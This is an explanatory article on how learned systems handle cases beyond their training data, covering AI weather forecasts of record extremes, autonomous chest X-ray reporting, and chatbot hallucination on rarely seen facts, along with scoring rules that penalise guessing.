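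Sun and colleagues also checked whether the networks had failed because they broke a law of physics. In a real cyclone, the pressure that pushes air inwards closely balances the forces that push it outwards. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance whether or not the network had seen strong storms, so missing examples better explain the failure. The experiment tested only one model and one kind of storm. The researchers expect newer models to share the weakness because they learn similarly, but retraining those models from scratch would cost far more.

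A flood in Dubai in April 2024 was a natural test of the same idea. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that an area 100 km square around the city received an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead. FuXi, a Chinese AI model, got the timing and place right but forecast less than 33 mm.

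The researchers found many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. They call learning from such storms translocation, as opposed to extrapolation from weaker storms in the same place. They did not retrain GraphCast without the other storms, so translocation is only a likely explanation for its success. FuXi did much worse with similar training data. GraphCast also did poorly at forecasting the hemisphere's heaviest rainfall of this type, for which few or no stronger examples exist.

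### Records in every part of the world

Results from single storms can mislead, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested forecasts for all land except Antarctica. They divided the land into grid cells and found each cell's highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They then looked for later weather that exceeded those limits. Counting each cell at each moment separately, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone.

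Across all weather, the AI models mostly beat HRES. But on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather at nearly every forecast length. The AI models underestimated both how often records occurred and how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and expected AI models that forecast a range of outcomes to have similar trouble because they learn from the same history.

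Two groups challenged that conclusion in October 2026. They argued that much of the apparent weakness came from comparing different kinds of forecast and from how Zhang and colleagues chose which cases to score.

### Why squared error mutes extremes

The AI models in that comparison give a single forecast, and their training penalises the square of the error or something close to it. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 44°C, and the local record is 42°C. A forecast of 40°C will be wrong by 4 degrees either way, for a squared error of 16. A forecast of 44°C will be exactly right half the time and wrong by 8 degrees the other half, for an average of 32. In general, if Y is the uncertain temperature and x is the forecast,

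expected squared error = variance of Y + (x − mean of Y)²

so the best forecast is always the mean. A perfectly trained model will therefore forecast 40°C and never mention a record, even though the chance of one is 50 per cent. HRES simulates one possible future, which might be the one with 36°C or the one with 44°C. It will forecast more records than the average does, but some of them won't happen.

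Scoring only the records that occurred makes this difference look like a difference in skill. On days that reach 44°C, the forecast of 40°C is 4 degrees too low. Someone who forecasts 44°C every day gets a perfect score, because false alarms on other days don't count. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

A forecast that is best on average can also produce errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken. If that forecast is 40°C, it will be 3 degrees too low on a day that reaches 43°C and 5 degrees too low on a day that reaches 45°C. Growing errors alone therefore do not show that a model has a cap on the temperatures it can forecast.

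Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran other tests. They scored only the cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, and they separately compared how many records each model correctly forecast for a given share of false alarms. HRES did better in both tests.

Zhang then joined a study that scored the same forecasts in several ways. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three AI models, including Microsoft's Aurora, on records set in 2022. Their miss and false-alarm rates give the following counts for every 100 records that occurred:

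| Model | Heat records forecast | False heat alarms | Wind records forecast | False wind alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 99 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 4 | 14 |

HRES scored better than the AI models when only the records that occurred were counted. At longer range, the AI models, especially Aurora, generally scored better on a measure that also counted false alarms and can penalise them three times as heavily as misses. Most of these differences shrank when the researchers corrected each model's tendency to forecast too many or too few records. The forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes, except Pangu-Weather's, which contained less.

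Which model is more useful depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For every 100 heat records, HRES caught 26 more than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms. HRES is the better choice if a missed record does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm, which seems likely for a deadly heatwave but not for every use of a forecast. Messori and colleagues describe a study of ECMWF's own AI model with a similar result. HRES was more valuable where protection cost little compared with the possible loss, and the AI model was more valuable where protection was expensive.

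### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Newer AI models avoid the problem with averages by producing an ensemble of forecasts. In the earlier example, about half of them would show 36°C and half 44°C, so a forecaster could infer a 50 per cent chance of a record. A standard way to judge such probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record fell, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all cases. Exaggerating the chance of a record worsens the expected score, which is best when the forecast states the true probability.

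Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, used this approach to compare two of Google DeepMind's AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one. The comparison covered forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Depending on the length of the forecast, 39 to 45 per cent of the heat records were hotter than any member of the ECMWF ensemble predicted. For WeatherNext 2, the better of the AI ensembles, the share was 9 to 17 per cent. Three days ahead, its Brier score for records was 24 per cent better than ECMWF's.

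The share of records above every ensemble member counts only records that occurred, so an ensemble can lower it by spreading its forecasts more widely. A standard statistical correction cut the ECMWF ensemble's share to between 9 and 16 per cent, as good as WeatherNext 2's. Many of the physics-based ensemble's misses therefore came from forecasts that were too narrowly spread or too cool, which is easy to fix. But the correction improved the Brier score by only 14 per cent, so WeatherNext 2 kept a real lead on that measure.

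The result also depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues judged the forecasts mainly against the starting conditions of HRES, which are ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the time. Those data contain 795,818 heat records for 2022, while ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost much of their lead and were sometimes behind.

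The researchers also checked the forecasts against thermometer readings at 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles again had better Brier scores than ECMWF. Of the records set at individual stations, 50 to 52 per cent lay outside anything the AI ensembles had forecast, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for ECMWF. This is probably the fairest of the three comparisons, and it shows a smaller gap than the headline figures.

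*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles two to ten days ahead, on a coarser grid, and added cold and wind. Its main score measures forecasts of both the probability and the size of a record, and it counts false alarms. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles were 18 to 34 per cent better than ECMWF's at the edge of the historical record. For temperatures that exceeded the record by twice the normal year-to-year variation in the local monthly maximum, their advantage grew to between 55 and 62 per cent, whereas a cap would be expected to shrink it.

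That larger lead is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 28 cases in the year were that extreme, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwave. Much of the improvement came from days without a record, because the ECMWF ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times too often. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but it is different from forecasting an unprecedented heatwave. On the 28 record cases, WeatherNext 2 was 18 per cent worse than ECMWF by a similar score. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that they defined the records with ERA5, which may favour models trained on it.

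All four AI ensembles were at least a third better than ECMWF's at forecasting cold records two days ahead, and for the most extreme cold they were also better on the events that happened. For wind, three of them were 16 to 19 per cent better two days ahead, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29 per cent worse. Ten days ahead, two of those three were slightly worse than ECMWF's on the most extreme winds.

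The group also repeated the earlier comparison of single forecasts. For temperature, changing only the reference data could change which forecast had the smaller error. For wind records that occurred, HRES had the smaller error in every combination they tried. Squared error may explain part of this, since averaging blurs sharp peaks and wind has sharper peaks than temperature. But nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

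### Whether the findings conflict

The replies weaken the case that AI models generally cannot forecast beyond past records, but they do not contradict the cyclone experiment. All versions of FourCastNet were trained to minimize the same kind of error and tested on the same storms. The muting of extremes affected every version, so it cannot explain why only the versions trained without strong cyclones failed so badly.

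The studies also use "unprecedented" differently. In the studies of records, it means weather beyond the past limit for one place in one month. Van Velthoven and colleagues themselves warn that a new local record may resemble familiar weather from elsewhere. A temperature that breaks the April record in Paris may be normal there in July, or normal in Madrid in April, so a global model's training data probably includes something similar. The networks trained without strong cyclones had no similar examples from anywhere in the world.

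The evidence suggests that learned systems can often handle an event that is new to a place if their training data includes the same mechanism at similar strength elsewhere, but are unreliable if the event is stronger than anything of its kind in the data. Heat records in the world's hottest regions may be closer to the second case, because there are no hotter regions to learn from, and a warming climate will produce more of these records. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still have trouble extrapolating, but they found that the AI ensembles were no worse than the physics-based one at forecasting the heat records of 2022.

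### Running both kinds of model

Forecasting centres can use both learned and physics-based models. ECMWF has developed a learned model, AIFS, while continuing to run and improve its physics-based system. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has also built a global AI system. In 2025, its National Hurricane Center had both AI systems available for evaluation, along with a hurricane model it had helped Google DeepMind develop.

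According to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, the center first used AI models in its real-time work in the 2025 season. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes that year, more than in any year on record except 2005. The average of the Google DeepMind ensemble predicted Atlantic storm tracks slightly better than the center's official forecast from 12 hours to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it did very well from two to five days ahead.

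The physics-based models had mixed results. The main American one, the GFS, had an average five-day track error of about 360 nautical miles, compared with 165 for DeepMind's model, according to preliminary figures in heise online's *AI beats meteorologists*. But ECMWF's physics-based model came close to DeepMind's at four and five days, so the gap reflects the weaknesses of the GFS more than those of physics-based forecasting.

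DeepMind's model also predicted intensity well, which general AI weather models tend to do poorly. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it beat the official intensity forecast at most forecast lengths in 2025. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that it was trained on 45 years of cyclone records as well as global weather, which may explain its accuracy. The official forecasts were still better than the models at predicting when a storm would strengthen rapidly, one of the hardest forecasting tasks.

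The model's best-known success was Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 with winds of 185 miles per hour. A week earlier, forecast models differed on its path, but Michigan Public (2025) reports that DeepMind's model correctly predicted both the path and the Category 5 strength. Melissa was rare, but the 45 years of records include many earlier Category 5 storms, so this success is consistent with the FourCastNet experiment.

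DeepMind's model led again in 2026. Up to 10 September, its storm track forecasts for the Atlantic and the Pacific had been more accurate than the center's and those of any other publicly available model, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

Even so, human forecasters issue the warnings and decide what to tell the public, after comparing the model with physics-based ones. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the two kinds of model make different types of errors, which helps forecasters judge the uncertainty. He also says traditional models did better on some storms in 2025.

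A physics-based model is a useful check because gaps in the training data do not affect its equations. If a learned model forecast that a storm like Lee would weaken while a physics-based model forecast rapid strengthening, forecasters would know that at least one forecast was wrong. Adding more learned models would be a poorer check, because Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models they tested tended to go wrong on the same records. They recommend running learned and physics-based models in parallel. Forecasters still cannot tell from a disagreement alone which model is right, and the learned model was right before Melissa.

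Centres can also combine machine-learning and physics models in a single forecast. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, researchers fed the large-scale weather predicted by Pangu-Weather into a detailed regional physics model. Messori and colleagues report that this gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days using large-scale weather from the physics-based GFS. They found that such combinations produced some of the largest and most consistent gains for extreme weather.

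This arrangement requires centres to keep paying for physics-based models that the AI models often beat. But the AI models also depend on them, because ERA5 and the starting conditions for most AI forecasts come from physics-based models. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that if physics-based modelling deteriorates, the data and starting conditions that AI models rely on will too.

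## Chest X-rays: a system that reports only the scans it is sure of

Some X-ray software handles the easy cases alone and leaves the rest to people, whereas in weather forecasting people see every forecast before they issue a warning. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, checks a chest X-ray for 75 kinds of abnormality. If it finds none, it writes a report that the scan is normal. Otherwise, it forwards the scan to a radiologist. In 2022 it became the first autonomous image-reading system with a CE mark for medical devices, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. The mark allows Oxipit to sell it across the European Economic Area.

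Chest X-rays suit this approach because they are numerous and a large share are normal. At Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, about half are normal, and Oxipit reports that each scan used to take a radiologist or trainee three to four minutes.

### Scores, thresholds and coverage

A system needs a score to decide when to abstain. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* tested a system in 2026 that gives each scan a score from 1 to 100 for each of eight targets, such as fluid around the lungs or a fracture. If no score exceeds the manufacturer's threshold of 50, the output is "No Findings". A hospital that wanted to clear scans without a radiologist would act on that output and send all other scans to a radiologist. It would probably use a stricter threshold.

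Two measures describe the result:

sensitivity = abnormal scans referred ÷ all abnormal scans

coverage = scans cleared ÷ all scans

Many studies also give the share of normal scans cleared, which shows how much of the possible saving the system achieves.

Most normal scans get low scores and most abnormal ones get high scores, but the two groups overlap. A faint tumour, for example, may score lower than a healthy chest with an oddly shaped rib. A very strict threshold misses almost nothing but clears few scans. Loosening it raises coverage but lowers sensitivity, because the system clears more normal scans along with the abnormal ones whose scores fall in the same range.

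### The Danish study

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested ChestLink on past scans of 1,529 adults from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. The patients came from emergency departments, wards and outpatient clinics. Three chest radiologists classed 429 of the scans as normal and 1,100 as abnormal, including 617 that were critically abnormal.

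ChestLink referred 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal scans, a sensitivity of 99.1 per cent, and cleared the other ten by mistake. One of those ten was a critical scan that showed a faint sign of pneumonia, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. ChestLink also cleared 120 of the 429 normal scans, or 28 per cent. In total, it cleared 130 of the 1,529 scans, a coverage of 8.5 per cent.

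Those ten mistakes were 0.9 per cent of the abnormal scans but 7.7 per cent of the cleared scans. The second figure matters more to a doctor who receives a cleared report, and it depends heavily on who the patients are.

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 scans, of which 6,000 are abnormal, and the software performs as it did in Denmark. It clears 0.9 per cent of the abnormal scans, which is 54, and 28 per cent of the 4,000 normal ones, which is 1,120. The share of cleared scans that are abnormal is then

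54 ÷ (54 + 1,120) = 4.6 per cent

If only 1,000 of the 10,000 scans are abnormal, the software clears 9 abnormal and 2,520 normal scans. The share of cleared scans that are abnormal falls to about 0.36 per cent, 13 times lower with the same software and threshold. This assumes that sensitivity stays the same, which is doubtful, because disease in apparently healthy people may be fainter.

RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes a 2024 study in which the same Danish group measured the effect of moving the threshold, using a commercial tool for a purpose its maker had not intended. At 99.9 per cent sensitivity, the tool cleared 24.5 per cent of normal scans. Lowering the sensitivity to 99 per cent raised that share to 47.1 per cent but added nine misses per 1,000 abnormal scans. Lowering it further to 98 per cent added another ten misses per 1,000 but raised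 the share cleared only to 52.7 per cent.

### Different patients, different risks

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that separates normal from abnormal scans. Their counts give the following results for four of them:

| Setting | Scans that were abnormal | Sensitivity | Coverage | Cleared scans that were abnormal |
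|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 72% | 99.1% | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| Singapore hospital | 61% | 97.6% | 28.6% | 5.0% |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 96.2% | 71.5% | 0.08% |
| Several sites in India | 0.3% | 66.7% | 99.8% | 0.10% |

The studies used different software, so their results can't be used to rank the products. The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal scans, yet only one in 1,000 of the scans it cleared was abnormal. If every scan had been cleared unread, three in 1,000 would have been abnormal. A low figure in the last column can therefore be due more to healthy patients than to good software.

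*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review from November 2026, describes a similar example from an emergency department. An AI tool's negative results for collapsed lung were right 99.7 per cent of the time, but only four of the 346 scans showed a collapsed lung, and the tool missed one of them. Ruling out a collapsed lung in every patient would have been right 98.8 per cent of the time.

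Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, meaning they followed new scans as they arrived. One was the Singapore study, and the other covered 575,549 scans from preventive check-ups in Moscow. The software cleared 54.8 per cent of the Moscow scans, and 290 of the cleared scans (0.09 per cent) were abnormal. The researchers estimated that the software cut costs by 43.7 per cent over five months.

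The Moscow study's reported sensitivity of 99.9 per cent is less convincing. Its counts show no false alarms, so all of the roughly 260,000 scans that the software referred counted as abnormal. That would make 45 per cent of the scans abnormal, but the review itself gives a usual range of 1 to 20 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the calculation treated every referred scan as abnormal. If 5 per cent of the scans were really abnormal, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of about 99 per cent. The figure of 0.09 per cent does not have this problem, but it depends on the researchers having found all the misses.

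Vasilev also led the Moscow study. The review calls the technology ready for clinical use but rates the certainty of the evidence as low. It suggests having two independent AI systems read each scan and sending doubtful cases to a radiologist, and predicts that this would eliminate clinically significant errors. That would work only if the two systems made errors on different scans. AI weather models tended to go wrong on the same records, and X-ray systems trained on similar images may also go wrong on the same scans.

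### Diseases that look normal to the software

Abstention helps only when a difficult scan gets an uncertain score. If the software confidently scores a scan showing a rare disease as normal, no radiologist sees the scan. The system with eight targets outputs "No Findings" for any disease outside its list, unless the disease resembles one of the eight. A list of 75 covers more diseases, but the system can still miss those it omits.

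A good average does not rule out such gaps. If a disease accounts for one in 1,000 abnormal scans, a test with 1,100 abnormal scans, like the Danish one, has about a one-in-three chance of containing no case of it.

The gaps can also involve common diseases. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a neural network that detected collapsed lungs. Many of the patients in the network's data already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Given one scan with a collapsed lung and one without, the network ranked the first higher 94 per cent of the time if the patient with the collapsed lung had a drain, but only 77 per cent of the time if not. It had probably learned to recognise drains as well as collapsed lungs. The overall figure of 87 per cent hid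 the network's weakness on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

Results also vary by finding for Oxipit's ChestEye, which ChestLink uses to look for abnormalities. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* tested ChestEye on 1,470 patients, nearly all of them outpatients. Its accuracy for enlarged hearts was 93 per cent, but it detected only 29 of 116. It found 36 of 65 nodules, small spots that can be early cancers, and labelled 93 of 263 abnormal scans as having no findings. These rates do not apply to ChestLink, which clears only scans it classes as normal with high confidence, but they show that a high average accuracy can hide many missed abnormalities.

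*Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026) found that three AI systems detected more suspected lung cancers than the first human readers did. But the systems' detection rates fell as the lesions became harder to see, with the sharpest drop for the faintest ones.

Developers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. Some detectors look for low confidence, while others measure how far a scan's internal representation in the network lies from those of the training scans. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested popular methods on chest X-rays, eye images and tissue slides. The methods worked well on some kinds of unfamiliar image but failed on those close to the training data. This is a serious weakness because an X-ray of a chest with an unfamiliar disease still looks mostly ordinary. *OpenMIBOOD*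 (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 methods on 14 medical data sets and found that results from everyday photographs did not carry over to medical images.

Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* describes a Stanford study in which newer, general-purpose AI models did well on chest X-ray tests and wrote detailed explanations of supposed findings without receiving the images. Checking that an image is present would prevent this failure, but it would not help with an unfamiliar disease.

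Radiologists can monitor the overall rate of misses by reading a random sample of the cleared scans. At a rate of 0.36 per cent, they would find one abnormal scan in about 280. But if a particular disease accounted for one in 100 misses, they would have to read about 28,000 scans, on average, to find one case.

### What radiologists miss

Radiologists also miss abnormalities. In the Danish study, the hospitals' original reports identified 72.3 per cent of abnormal scans and 93.5 per cent of critical ones, compared with 99.1 and 99.8 per cent for ChestLink. The comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because ChestLink also referred 72 per cent of the normal scans, and a radiologist who flagged that many normal scans would also miss fewer abnormal ones.

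Estimates of how often radiologists miss findings vary widely with the method used. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a check of 25,104 scans at two hospitals, in which software flagged possible disagreements with 5,289 of the radiologists' reports. An outside radiologist judged that 47 of these were relevant misses, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35, or about one in 700 of all the scans checked. This count is a minimum because it excludes anything the software also missed.

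Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* reports a much larger gap. On 100,000 chest X-rays that radiologists had read without AI, the company's models found an average of 43 per cent more confirmed cases of ten conditions than the radiologists had, and 57.5 per cent more for lung nodules and masses. Panels of radiologists confirmed the findings without knowing whether they came from the AI or the original report.

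The severity of the misses matters as well as their number. In the 2024 Danish study, when the researchers set the AI tool to the same overall sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, its rate of critical misses was 2.2 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for the reports, according to Links Medicus. The tool matched or beat the reports on critical misses only at sensitivities of 95.4 per cent or more.

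A system like ChestLink sends abnormal scans to the same radiologists who read them before, and they can still overlook disease however sensitive the software is. Clearing scans automatically therefore adds the software's misses to theirs, unless they read the remaining scans more carefully or would have missed the same cases themselves.

According to *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, radiologists in the Chinese city of Yichang had identified 70 of the 273 tuberculosis cases among 93,319 scans, while the AI flagged 229 of the cases, including all 70. If radiologists had read only the scans that the AI flagged, their workload would have fallen by 85.5 per cent without missing any of those 70 cases. They would also have found up to 159 more, but only if they had accepted the AI's findings on scans where they had not identified tuberculosis themselves.

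A hospital therefore most needs to know how many cleared scans contain something important that a radiologist would have reported. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a UK comparison of ChestLink's results with clinicians' reports on 82,761 scans. ChestLink cleared 9,821 of the scans that clinicians had called normal, or 26.5 per cent. It also cleared 426 scans on which clinicians had reported an abnormality. The researchers considered 15 of these clinically significant, or about 15 for every 10,000 scans cleared. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how much harm the delayed diagnoses would do and how radiologists would use the time saved.

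### Where software may work alone

Europe allows the sale of such systems, but few hospitals let them work alone. The clearest examples are in Lithuania, where clinics use the software for check-ups of healthy people. Oxipit says that ChestLink clears about 80 per cent of X-rays from occupational health checks at Šeškinės Poliklinika, a large public clinic, and that the examining doctor can act on the result immediately. Payment rules still require a radiologist to sign off every report. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that a clinic in Kaunas also uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups.

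The clinic's 80 per cent is far above the 28 per cent of normal scans that ChestLink cleared in Denmark. Either check-up scans are much easier or the clinic uses a looser threshold. Oxipit gives no figure for the abnormal scans missed at the clinic, but limiting the system to check-ups greatly reduces the number it can miss.

Leiden has tested ChestLink on about 20,000 scans. At 99.9 per cent sensitivity, it could clear 15 to 20 per cent of them. But the hospital has not let it report alone, because it interprets Dutch law and the EU's AI Act as requiring a physician to check a diagnosis before anyone passes it on. The AI Act also applies in Lithuania, so the difference probably comes from national rules or from how each hospital interprets them. In Norway, the Vestre Viken hospital trust began a pilot in 2025 in which ChestLink drafts normal reports for radiologists to review. Oxipit (2025)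 quotes a project leader there who hopes to remove that review once the trust documents the system's safety.

The approach is spreading to other scans. Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the company Vara received European certification in September for software that reports normal breast-screening scans without direct review by a radiologist.

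The United States has been more cautious. In 2020 two radiology societies urged the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) not to permit autonomous systems yet, as AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports. By June 2026 the FDA had not authorised any of the new AI models that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to sign, although some practices were using them in research studies, according to a news digest from the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026). The FDA has given at least two of these tools a "breakthrough" designation, but Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that this is not permission to sell them.

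Some hospital managers want to go further. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that AI could already replace many radiologists if regulators allowed it. He proposed that radiologists read only the breast scans that AI flags as abnormal. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, replied that AI-only readings would immediately harm and kill patients. In an August paper, the FDA asked for comments on a possible way to assess generative AI devices, modelled loosely on how physicians train and qualify. This approach would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use, but the paper sets no rules.

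## Chatbots: questions about facts that the training data barely contains

More than a billion people use AI, even though edge cases should count heavily against a general chatbot. ChestLink examines only chest X-rays, whereas a chatbot accepts any question a user can type, which makes it close to an unrestricted system.

Users can ask a chatbot anything, but they also limit the harm its mistakes cause. Someone who asks for a recipe, a draft letter or help with a spreadsheet can usually see when the result is bad and loses little by ignoring it. Brooks made the same point about search engines. Harm is more likely when users can't recognise a wrong answer and rely on it. This is a particular problem with obscure facts, because someone who could spot a false answer would rarely have needed to ask.

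Developers cannot anticipate every request. Actuaries Digital's *The Unfortunate Preponderance of Edge Cases* describes how Google adjusted its Gemini image generator to show a more diverse mix of people. The change worked in many cases, but it also produced historically inaccurate pictures of German soldiers in the Second World War and of America's Founding Fathers, which Google had to fix in a hurry.

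### Facts that appear only once

Chatbots run on language models, which learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that such a model produces.

In an early study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found that models answered a question correctly more often when more training documents mentioned the people, places or things in the question and its answer. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions about facts that appeared in few training documents.

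Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, then proved that some of these errors follow from the way models learn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". Their result concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays,

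error rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once

If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong.

In that example, the Good-Turing estimate implies that about a fifth of future birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays are not in the data. A birthday can't be inferred from a name, so a guessed date is wrong 364 times out of 365. The model could avoid the error by saying "I don't know", but a base model imitates its training text, and the writers of that text stated a date.

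The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Someone mixes true statements with an equal number of false ones and uses the model to sort them, accepting any statement to which the model gives a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues showed that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting. If a birthday is missing from the data, nothing distinguishes the true date from the false ones, and sorting is wrong half the time. Doubling that rate gives 100 per cent, so the model gets nearly all such birthdays wrong.

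The full bound subtracts three corrections. With at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, m is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. A calibrated model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text it imitates.

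Suppose the data contain 100 million birthday statements, of which 20 million are the only one about that person. Then s is 0.20 and m is 364, so the first two corrections are about 0.005 and 0.015. If δ is zero, the model gets at least 18 per cent of the questions wrong. With only a million statements and the same share of single mentions, the second correction grows to about 0.118, and the minimum falls to about 8 per cent. The theorem also shows that the bound could not be much higher in the larger example, because some calibrated method would get no more than about 20 per cent wrong.

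The proof assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, so the model cannot work it out by reasoning. It also assumes that there is only one way to write each fact, that questions come in the same proportions as in the training data, and that the training data contain no errors. Real data do contain errors, which would probably make the model worse.

Calibration is the one condition of the bound that a chatbot need not meet. Training a model to predict text pushes δ towards zero, because a model whose probabilities were too high or too low overall could lower its training loss by rescaling them. Later training need not preserve this calibration. A chatbot that says "I don't know" more often than its training text does is poorly calibrated in this sense, so the bound allows it to make fewer errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore rejects the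 claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". This program would never hallucinate, but few people would want it as a general chatbot.

Simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) support the theory. Hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations.

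Rare facts do not explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references, even though publications usually appear many times online, in journals, on personal pages and in reference lists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of their paper, that neural networks may store such details less reliably than a database would. The 2025 version describes a model that repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", a failure that more data about rare facts would not have fixed. The model probably miscounted because it processed text in chunks rather than letters, and a related model that spelled the word out step by step got it right.

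### Tests that reward guessing

The further training that turns a base model into a chatbot can teach it to abstain, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

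On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 2.6 per cent. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 63.2 per cent. Although o4-mini answered more questions correctly, GPT-5-mini was right on 43 per cent of the questions it answered, compared with 21 per cent for o4-mini.

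Examiners can remove the reward for guessing by charging for mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right expects to earn

p − (1 − p)L

from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, examiners should therefore set

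L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. With a penalty of 3, GPT-5-mini would have scored −46 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −210, so both would have done better by never answering.

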